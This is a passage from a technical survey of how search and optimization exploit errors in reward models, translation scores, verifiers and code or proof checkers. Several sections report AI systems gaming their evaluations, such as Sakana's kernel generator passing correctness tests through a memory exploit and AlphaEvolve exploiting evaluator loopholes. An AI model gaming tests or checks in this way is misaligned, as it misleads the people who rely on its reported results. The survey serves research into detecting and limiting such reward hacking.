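Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and asked how the safe amount of pressure depends on the proxy's training data. Their theory treats the task as picking the best of many normally distributed values with only *M* comparisons as a guide. The achievable gain then grows roughly as

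$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

More selection pressure helps until *K* is about log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further selection, and the system risks selecting for errors. The achievable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M* but raises the gain by only about 41%.

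They varied *M* from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy at any *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The test therefore barely distinguishes the two, but it clearly rules out growth in proportion to *M* or its square root.

The same pattern appeared when an idealized version of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n. This version took 8,192 answers from the original model and gave exponentially more weight to those with higher scores, which is the optimal rule under a KL penalty. It involved no training, but it is further evidence that the reward model's quality matters more than whether developers optimize against it by search or by training.

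A decline isn't inevitable for every reward model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that, as *n* grows, the expected true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That allows four patterns:

- It rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls.
- It falls and then rises.
- It falls throughout.

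If true reward rises and then falls, the best place to stop is the peak, which Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. Developers therefore need some true scores, perhaps from a slower and better judge, but only for a one-time calibration.

They also studied a softer form of best-of-n, which draws *n* answers and picks one at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the proxy score at a rate *λ*. At *λ* = 0 every answer is equally likely, and at very large *λ* the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. The true reward peaks at the *λ* where its covariance with the proxy score, among the selected answers, reaches zero, and raising *λ* further no longer favors better answers.

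In one experiment, the proxy was exact for most of 60,000 answers to a single prompt but ranked the top few percent in the wrong order. With the top 5% reversed, tuning *λ* improved the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once *n* reached about 50. That threshold makes sense because the chance that the best answer falls in the top 5% rises from about 40% with ten answers to 92% with fifty.

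They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one. With some of these proxies, the true reward showed the familiar rise and fall, and tuning *λ* kept it at its peak. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was *λ* = 0, which gives the proxy no weight.

### Using more computation without adding pressure

In ordinary best-of-n, one number controls both how many answers the system considers and how strongly it trusts the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed what this costs. They compared best-of-n with a better policy *π\** and measured how well the original model covers that policy's answers:

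$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

If *π\** gives only good answers, in their original proportions, and the original model produces a good answer once in 50 attempts, then *C* = 50. Let *ε* be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original model's answers, and *R*ₘₐₓ the highest possible reward. For large enough *n*, the amount by which best-of-n falls short of *π\** is at most a constant times

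$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

As *n* grows, the left-hand term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the right-hand term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a particular reward model may do much better. But Huang and colleagues also constructed cases where the harm grows with the square root of *n*. Even with the best choice of *n*, the worst-case shortfall scales with *ε*^(2/3) for best-of-n and with *ε* for an ideal method. Ignoring other factors, an *ε* of 0.001 gives 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the ideal method.

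Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses separate settings for computation and pressure. It aims to sample from

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\frac{R(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where *λ* makes the probabilities add up to one and *β* sets the degree of caution. An answer's weight rises in a straight line with its score rather than exponentially, so no answer becomes more than roughly *R*ₘₐₓ/*β* times as likely as before. Extra samples only bring the system closer to this fixed distribution. Performance can still slip a little if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level however large *n* becomes.

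Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on several tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they used up to 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the original model.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
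| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-n made the answers worse only with the weakest reward model. With the two strongest, the pessimistic method had no measurable benefit. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because the researchers reported results for its best setting of *β* but did not similarly tune *n* for best-of-n.

### Quantilizers

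An older proposal limits the pressure without estimating the scorer's error. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

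Selecting from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as before. Whatever harm the proxy fails to measure, its expected amount is therefore at most ten times what the base distribution would cause. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{cost}]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{cost}]$$

for any cost that is never negative. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected proxy score. *when to use quantilization*, a later forum post, points out that this guarantee suits cases where the hidden part of the designers' values could be any cost at all. Someone who knows more about the hidden costs may be able to do better.

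Best-of-10 also makes any answer at most ten times as likely, so it satisfies the same bound. But the bound for best-of-*n* loosens as *n* grows, while a quantilizer's stays fixed. With the rare huge errors in the earlier table, a quantilizer that uses the top tenth has an expected true value of about 1.74 however many answers it samples, compared with 2.27 for best-of-100 and 0.02 for best-of-5,000.

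The protection depends on the base distribution. If people already take disastrous actions fairly often, making those actions ten times as likely may be unacceptable, and if good actions are extremely rare, the quantilizer will seldom choose one. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. An agent that picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

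### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

RLHF developers usually limit optimization pressure by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the original model. This can fail completely when the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that, in this case, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

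Suppose the probability of a reward above *t* is *t*⁻³ for every *t* greater than 1. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. A new policy could produce them once in a thousand answers and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by about 15, but its KL divergence from the original policy would be only about 0.02 nats, roughly a hundredth of the figure for best-of-16. If those rewards come from errors in the learned reward, the new policy is no better than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

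The penalty fails here because it averages over all answers, and 999 in every 1,000 are unchanged. A quantilizer avoids this by limiting the change in each answer's probability. Best-of-n would need at least a billion samples to raise an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also proved an opposite result for light-tailed errors that are independent of true value. In that case, if true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the best policy's true value grow without bound. They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 answers from a chat model were close to normally distributed. A gradient-based search for high-scoring text also found nothing that would let a policy gain much reward with little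 divergence. A policy that used the best text from the search 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts, so it can't exclude worse cases.

If open reward models have light tails, errors independent of true value can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value depend on each other, so that whatever produces a large error also makes the answer worse. A KL penalty does not remove that dependence. In the 2022 experiments, adding one had about the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

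### Safety filters

Many systems use a second learned model to remove unsafe answers before choosing the highest-scoring one. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) showed that a larger search can make this combination less safe. The filter lets some unsafe answers through, and the reward model may then rate those above the safe ones.

In the simplest example, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The unsafe answers that pass have a lower true reward than the safe ones, but the reward model's errors on them have five times the spread. The share of returned answers that are unsafe rises from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. This happens even though all the errors are normally distributed, with no heavy tail, because they tend to be larger on the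 unsafe answers.

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 adversarial prompts. They drew 256 answers to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and ranked those that passed with the Beaver reward model. A separate, imperfect classifier labeled the answers as safe or unsafe. The unsafe share of the returned answers rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256.

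Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, while keeping the same answers, filter and safety labels, reduced the unsafe share to 6.8%. With either reward model, 1.6% of returned answers were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. In the remaining unsafe cases, a safe answer was available, but the reward model rated an unsafe one higher. These cases made up 11.7% of returned answers with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

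They also tested a version of the pessimistic method on the filtered answers. This kept the share of unsafe answers closer to what random choice among them would give, which helped with Beaver. With Skywork, it did slightly worse than ordinary best-of-n, at 8.7%, because Skywork already tended to rank unsafe answers lower.

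## Machine translation: when exact search finds the empty sentence

Best-of-n sampling rarely finds the answer that a reward model would rate highest among all possible answers. Machine translation researchers got further with trained translation networks. Between about 2017 and 2021, they studied what happens as a search approaches a network's highest-scoring output, and in 2019 two of them found that output for every sentence in a standard test set. For more than half of the sentences, it was an empty translation.

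### Greedy, beam and exact search

A neural translation model writes from left to right. Given the source sentence *x* and the words written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word and to a special symbol that ends the sentence. The score of a whole translation *y* is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log P(y_j\mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},x)$$

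The same network therefore proposes the options and scores them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe, so no program can list them all.

Greedy search picks the most likely word at each step and never revises its choices. Beam search keeps several partial translations instead. At each step it extends each of them with every possible next word and keeps the *n* highest-scoring results, where *n* is the beam width. Finished translations stay among the candidates, and the search stops when one of them has the highest score.

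Exact search is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, made it feasible by using the fact that a partial translation's score can only fall as it grows, because each added word multiplies the probability by a number below one. Their program starts with the beam search result's score as a threshold, drops any partial translation that falls below it, and raises the threshold whenever it finds a better complete translation.

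### Why no words can beat ten

Suppose a sentence needs a ten-word translation. At each step, the model gives the most likely next word a probability of 0.4, because several other words would do nearly as well. It also gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the translation before the first word. Even if the model is certain to stop after the tenth word, the best ten-word translation has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, which makes the empty translation almost ten times as likely.

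Greedy search never finds the empty translation, because at the first step it chooses a word with probability 0.4 over the empty translation's 0.001. A beam of width five also drops it if at least five words have probabilities above 0.001. A much wider beam keeps it. After eight words, every other candidate has fallen below 0.0007, so the empty translation ranks first and the search stops.

If the model assigned a higher probability to each word, the problem would disappear. At 0.95 per word, the ten-word translation would have a probability of about 0.6.

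### What exact search found

Stahlberg and Byrne ran all three searches on the 2,169 sentences of the English–German test set from WMT15, the 2015 edition of an annual translation competition. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one and penalizes translations that are too short. A search error is a sentence for which the search fails to find the translation the model scores highest.

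| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

A beam of width 100 took ten times as long as a beam of width 10 and still made search errors on 53.6% of sentences. As the small example suggests, the problem was worst for long sentences. The best-scoring translation was empty for almost all sentences with more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). Other network designs had the same problem. The strongest model tested, a larger one built for a competition, still gave its best score to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences.

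Banning very short outputs didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of those the model scored highest were still only 30% to 50% as long. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU and beam search 37.0, on the roughly half of the test set where the slower exact search finished. Most of the damage therefore came from one error in the model's scores, which were too high for short outputs. Exact search did no harm when the length was fixed in advance.

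### The beam search curse

Developers had already seen a milder form of the problem. Older translation systems, built from tables of phrases, worked well with beams of 100 to 500. Neural systems got worse with beams wider than about five or ten, and in 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles listed this among the six biggest challenges for neural translation. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) traced the decline to length. A wider beam is more likely to include the end symbol early, which produces shorter candidates, and these tend to score higher.

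The usual remedy was to divide the score by the number of words. Another was to add a fixed reward for each word. Yang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the right length from the source sentence and used it in a corrected score:

$$\hat S(x,y)=\min\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{L(x)}{|y|}\right)+\frac{\log P(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here |*y*| is the length of the translation and *L(x)* is the predicted length. The left-hand term is zero for a translation that is long enough and falls quickly for one that is too short.

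On a Chinese–English test, the uncorrected score with a beam of five gave 32.9 BLEU, and the translations were 13% too short. Dividing by length raised this to 34.3 with beams of about 40, and the corrected score raised it to 36.2. On the development data, quality under the corrected score kept improving as the beam widened, so the correction had made more search useful again, at least up to a width of about 40. Some of the gain may be specific to BLEU, since the left-hand term copies BLEU's penalty for short translations.

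Stahlberg and Byrne were less optimistic. When they divided scores by length, exact search produced translations of about the right length but scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of an ordinary beam search of width ten. They concluded that neural translation needed "just the right amount of beam search errors" and called this highly unsatisfactory. In the survey *Neural Machine Translation*, Stahlberg (2019) compared relying on such errors to fighting fire with fire. The beam width had to be retuned for each new network design or training method.

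The helpful search errors were systematic. A narrow beam drops the end symbol at the first step because other words are far likelier there, so it excludes the empty translation, which the full score overrates. This gives some support to Alex Turner's claim that an agent can avoid a scorer's mistakes by considering few alternatives from a sensible source. But developers knew which beam width was safe only because they could check the results against human translations.

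### Likelihood was never a measure of quality

These experiments scored translations by likelihood. The network had been trained to predict human translations one word at a time, but never to rank whole translations. The empty sentence is therefore weaker evidence about learned objectives than a similar failure by a reward model would be.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the problem was searching for the single most likely output, known as MAP decoding. They drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from several models. Depending on the language pair, the empty translation appeared for 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences, usually only once per sentence. The random samples also matched the length of human translations fairly well, while beam search outputs were usually too short.

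Even a perfect model could have an empty sentence as its most likely output. Suppose one training pair in a thousand is accidentally missing its translation, and translators would render a certain sentence in 100,000 equally common ways. A model that has learned this exactly gives the empty translation a probability of 0.001 and each good one about 0.00001. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, 2023) makes the general argument that a tiny amount of repetitive noise in the data is enough to spoil the most likely output, because each of the many good wordings has only a small probability. When Yoshida restricted exact search to outputs of a given length, the results were more fluent and stayed closer to the topic.

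KL divergence does not reveal this failure. A policy that always returns the output *y* has a divergence of −log *P(y)* from the original model. In the ten-word example, that is 6.9 nats for the empty translation and 9.2 for the best full one. Among policies that always return a single output, the one that returns the most likely output has the smallest divergence, however bad that output is.

Sampling once from the model almost entirely avoids the empty sentence, but the translations are poor. On German and English test sentences, Eikema and Aziz found that single samples averaged 23.6 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, while beam search averaged 37.1. Selecting among possible translations clearly helped, but it was hard to choose what to select for.

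### Tasks where exact search is harmless

In morphological inflection, a model receives a word and a grammatical description and produces the right form. For the German *Bruder* ("brother") in the genitive plural, the answer is *Brüder*. Nearly every input has only one correct answer, so a good model can put most of its probability on that answer.

In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) tested two kinds of model on 90 languages. With a Transformer, the type of network Stahlberg and Byrne used, the empty string was never the best-scoring output. Accuracy was 90.34% with greedy search and 90.37% with exact search. The other model, a neural version of the older hidden Markov model, was slightly less accurate with exact search (85.6%) than with greedy search (86.0%). It failed mostly on languages with little training data. For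 Zarma, which had only 56 training examples, its best-scoring output was empty 81% of the time.

Given these results, the trouble in translation may come from having many correct answers or from having too little data for such a large space of outputs. Forster and colleagues could not decide between these explanations.

Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, found evidence for the first explanation. They compared translation with grammar correction, using the same network design for both. Wide beams made translations worse, but the quality of grammar correction levelled off at a width of about ten, beyond which beam search made no search errors. The grammar model gave its most probable output 40% of the probability on average. Within translation, search errors were more common for sentences that human translators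 had translated in more varied ways, even among sentences of similar length. This correlation was weak, at 0.24. The two tasks also differed in their training data, so the amount of data may still matter.

### Searching against a quality metric

Eikema and Aziz proposed to replace the search for the most likely translation with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, an older method that they adapted to random samples from a neural model. The system draws a set *H* of translations and returns the one that is most similar to the others on average:

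$$y_{\text{MBR}}=\arg\max_{h\in H}\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{r\in H}u(h,r)$$

The function *u* measures how good *h* would be if *r* were the correct translation. An empty sentence resembles none of the others, so it scores badly even if it is the single most likely output.

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues at Google (2021) then used a learned metric for *u*. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, they drew 1,000 samples per sentence and chose among them with BLEURT, a network trained to predict human ratings. Professional translators marked the errors in the English–German results. Beam search averaged 2.03 error points per segment and BLEURT decoding 1.57, while a human translation had 0.39. The benefit depended on the metric, since decoding with YiSi, which was not trained on human ratings, averaged 2.45.

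Learned metrics such as BLEURT resemble reward models much more than likelihood does, and search also exploits their errors. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, repeated the exercise with 128 samples per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model. In human ratings for six language pairs, selecting with a single learned metric did not generally beat greedy search and in a few cases was significantly worse.

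In one example, a Chinese customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. Two metrics, MetricX and XCOMET, selected a fluent English translation in which the item is out of stock. Scoring the chosen translations with a different metric doesn't reliably expose such errors. Raters judged translations chosen with the metric MetricX-QE to be worse than greedy ones, yet six other learned metrics scored them higher.

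Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the earlier gains came mostly from better fluency, and that because modern language models are already fluent, there is less improvement left to offset the metrics' mistakes about meaning. Combining many metrics helped. The best combination, which chose the candidate with the best average rank across the metrics, clearly beat greedy search in the human ratings, though only one person rated each translation.

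Training on a metric can also exploit it. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) compared MBR decoding with using a metric only to select training examples, a mild form of training influence. Decoding distorted the metric's scores more. For English-to-Chinese translation, using the metric COMET to choose among just 20 candidates raised the COMET score but lowered chrF, a measure of matching character sequences, from 43.2 to 39.8. Selecting training data with a related metric improved both scores.

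Reinforcement learning puts far more pressure on the metric than data selection does. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found that models trained this way could learn to repeat the source sentence untranslated, which may get a perfect score from a metric that doesn't use a human translation for comparison. MetricX also gave a Korean sentence −2.36, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best), when the task called for Chinese. To fix this, they gave the lowest score to any output in the wrong language and rewarded translations whose words corresponded to those of the source.

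In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), who organized the 2025 WMT competition, warned that their automatic scores might favor systems that had used similar metrics to select their outputs. They left the official ranking to human judges.

Selecting translations with metrics remains common. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) drew 1,024 candidates per sentence and found that, for one translation model, about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their total gain with 128 candidates. Their main MBR tests used COMET both to choose the translations and to grade them, so human readers may not notice part of that gain.

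## Search for proofs and programs with fallible and exact checkers

A translation has no single correct answer to check it against, so a metric's mistakes can stay hidden until people read the output. Mistakes are often easier to catch in mathematics and programming, because anyone can run a program and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Researchers have run heavy searches in both fields with three kinds of scorer: a trained network that judges solutions, a test that programmers write by hand, and a proof checker. These scorers differ greatly in how many mistakes they contain for a search to find.

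### Learned verifiers

A language model solves a long math problem one step at a time, and an early mistake usually ruins the answer. A learned verifier is a second network that scores unfinished solutions so a search can drop bad ones early. An outcome verifier estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the right final answer. To train one, developers sample many solutions, label each as right or wrong by its final answer, and train the network to predict the label. A process verifier predicts whether each step is correct, so its training data needs a label for every step.

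Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used both kinds of verifier to guide a beam search. The search is like the one in machine translation, except that it adds a whole solution step at a time and ranks candidates by the verifier's score. At each step, the language model writes *K* candidates and the search keeps the *b* with the highest scores, until it has *b* complete solutions.

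They compared this with repeated sampling, in which the same model writes *b* solutions independently, without a verifier. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the *b* solutions is correct. The setup favored the search, which wrote eight candidate steps for every one it kept. The language models were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and the problems came from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems at five difficulty levels.

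On GSM8K, search guided by a process verifier scored over 20 percentage points higher than repeated sampling with a single solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by an outcome verifier at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The table shows the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B. In the bottom two rows, the training data contained only the other levels.

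| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
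| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The losses at 32 solutions mostly grow with difficulty, and they are larger when that difficulty level was missing from training. This is a drawback for guided search, since developers most want help with hard and unfamiliar problems.

### How a search loses a correct solution

Suppose the problem is to find the average speed of a car that drives half the distance of a trip at 30 miles per hour and the other half at 60. A correct solution might begin "Suppose the trip is 60 miles long". The first 30 miles then take an hour and the last 30 take half an hour, so the average is 40 miles per hour. A tempting mistake is to begin by averaging the two speeds, which gives 45.

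Suppose the verifier was trained on many problems in which averaging was right. It scores that opening 0.8 and the correct one 0.6, because the 60 miles appear nowhere in the question. If a quarter of the model's openings make the averaging mistake in various wordings, 16 candidates include about four bad ones, and a search that keeps the top eight still keeps some correct openings. With 64 candidates, about 16 are bad and they fill all eight places, so the search discards every correct opening and can't recover one at a later step.

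Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept *b* at eight and raised *K*. The extra candidates did not improve coverage and sometimes lowered it. In 77% to 89% of the problems that search with an outcome verifier failed to solve, the model had at some step written one or more partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer, but the search kept none of them. To decide whether a partial solution could still succeed, Yu and colleagues had the model complete it 4 or 16 times and checked whether any attempt reached the right answer.

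A small calculation shows why repeated sampling catches up. Suppose each independent attempt solves a problem with probability 0.1, and guided search solves 70% of problems at once but always prunes the correct path on the other 30%. Repeated sampling covers

$$1-0.9^{n}$$

of the problems after *n* attempts. That is 10% after one attempt, 72% after 12 and 97% after 32, while the guided search stays at 70%.

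In one test, choosing more randomly helped. The search used the softer rule from the debate over Turner's agents, which only makes higher-scored candidates more likely to be picked. With the randomness setting *T* at 10, a candidate scored 1 is only about 10% more likely to be picked than one scored 0. This nearly random choice kept a workable partial solution more often than strict ranking did, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and 11.2 on each of the two unfamiliar levels. These figures are for single selection steps, so they don't show how much a whole search would gain.

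The verifier did damage here through ordinary misrankings, which did not require giving any candidate an absurdly high score. The harm was also milder than in best-of-n sampling, where reward curves fell, because coverage still rose with more solutions, but more slowly than it did without a verifier. Both language models were small, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger verifiers or more training data would remove the problem.

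### A test that a program could fool

Programmers can often replace a learned verifier with a test of their own. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI released a system that used such a test to write faster kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's language for such processors. An evolutionary search then repeatedly altered the best kernels and kept the fastest results.

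Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outsiders who ran the kernels could not reproduce them. On February 22, two days after the paper's date, the company issued a statement, reproduced on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page, thanking a reader known as main_horse for finding that the system had cheated. According to the statement, the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In *Import AI 401* (2025), the AI writer Jack Clark described this as the system marking its own homework.

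*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a similar exploit in which kernels pass the test without doing anything. The test program first computes the correct answer for comparison and leaves it in memory. It then reads the same memory to get the kernel's output and finds the correct answer there. Other kernels in the lab's list call an existing library function instead of doing the work, or contain new CUDA code that never runs.

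The scoring rule makes this kind of cheating especially attractive to a search. A kernel's score is roughly

$$R(y)=\begin{cases}\text{speed-up of } y & \text{if } y \text{ passes the test}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A program that does no work is the fastest possible. It normally scores zero, but if a flaw in the test lets it pass, it gets one of the highest scores available. It also becomes a parent of later programs, because an evolutionary search builds on its best results. As with the overrated farm track in the route planner example, the search can favor a bad option because its score is too high, without any intention to cheat.

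The same danger exists in mathematical work. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model alters programs and an evaluator scores the results. The evaluator is fixed code that the user usually writes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. The paper's usual method was to evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, such as a graph with many edges and no triangles. One call to the language model could then start a search that used little compute to try millions of objects, all scored by the same evaluator.

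AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several. But Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which it found loopholes in the problem setup instead of real solutions. Some evaluators had gaps, and cheap language models used as judges were unreliable. Even a very small gap can be exploited. If a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it at only a thousand points, a strong optimizer can produce a function that is positive at all of those points and negative somewhere between them.

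*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, explains that once the checker is correct, the proposals can be anything from fixed patterns to random local changes. The mathematician's job is to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, is less confident that people can do this reliably. It found that programs that check constructed objects both accept wrong answers and reject right ones, so it requires formal proofs for a benchmark of open problems.

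### Why a proof checker leaves little to exploit

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A user states a theorem in it and writes a proof, and a computer checks that every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the target of a proof search for a theorem *T* as

$$\exists\,\pi:\ \text{Verifier}(\pi,T)=1$$

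That is, the search succeeds if it finds any proof π that the checker accepts. A valid proof scores one whether it is brilliant or clumsy, and a proof with a gap scores zero however persuasive it looks.

This matters more as problems get harder. Suppose each attempt produces a correct proof with probability *p*, and a wrong one that the checker accepts with probability *f*. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is

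$$\frac{p}{p+f}$$

When *f* is one in a thousand and one attempt in ten succeeds, 99% of accepted proofs are correct. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, the share falls to about 0.1%, and making more attempts doesn't raise it. Searching for a proof of a hard theorem therefore requires a checker that accepts wrong proofs far less often than the search finds correct ones. Lean comes close to *f* = 0, so a huge search may waste compute but is unlikely to return a false proof.

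Some ways to fool Lean's proof checking remain. Lean's reference manual describes a separate program, lean4checker, that guards against bugs in how Lean keeps track of proofs and against code that deliberately adds unchecked theorems. An attacker who built corrupt files could still get past it. People can fix these software flaws, and independent checkers make them harder to exploit.

A badly stated theorem is harder to guard against, because no proof checker can check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. This happened in November 2025 with problem 124 on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of open questions. Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, proved a Lean version of it without help. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean forum whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first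 confirm the formal statement.

The proof was valid, but the problem was easier than Erdős presumably intended. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the easy proof within hours. The search had exploited a mistake in the problem statement, the one kind of error that Lean cannot catch. In this case the result was harmless and even useful, because it exposed the omission.

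### Two proofs from late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables, each involving up to three of them, and the task is to decide whether some setting meets every condition. The hypothesis was that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

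$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

where *m* is the number of conditions. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, so the hypothesis is false.

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Lean version has (log log *n*)² in the exponent where the manuscript has log log *n*. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider compares the Lean statement with the intended result and finds it correct for this slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

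Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, a number with nearly 40,000 digits. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do better than that. The theorem is exactly the result complexity theorists wanted, but a company that had asked for it in the hope of a faster scheduling program would not have got one, even though the proof is correct.

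Little is public about how the searches ran. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) includes a statement that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement leaves out whether the tokens went into one long line of reasoning or many separate attempts.

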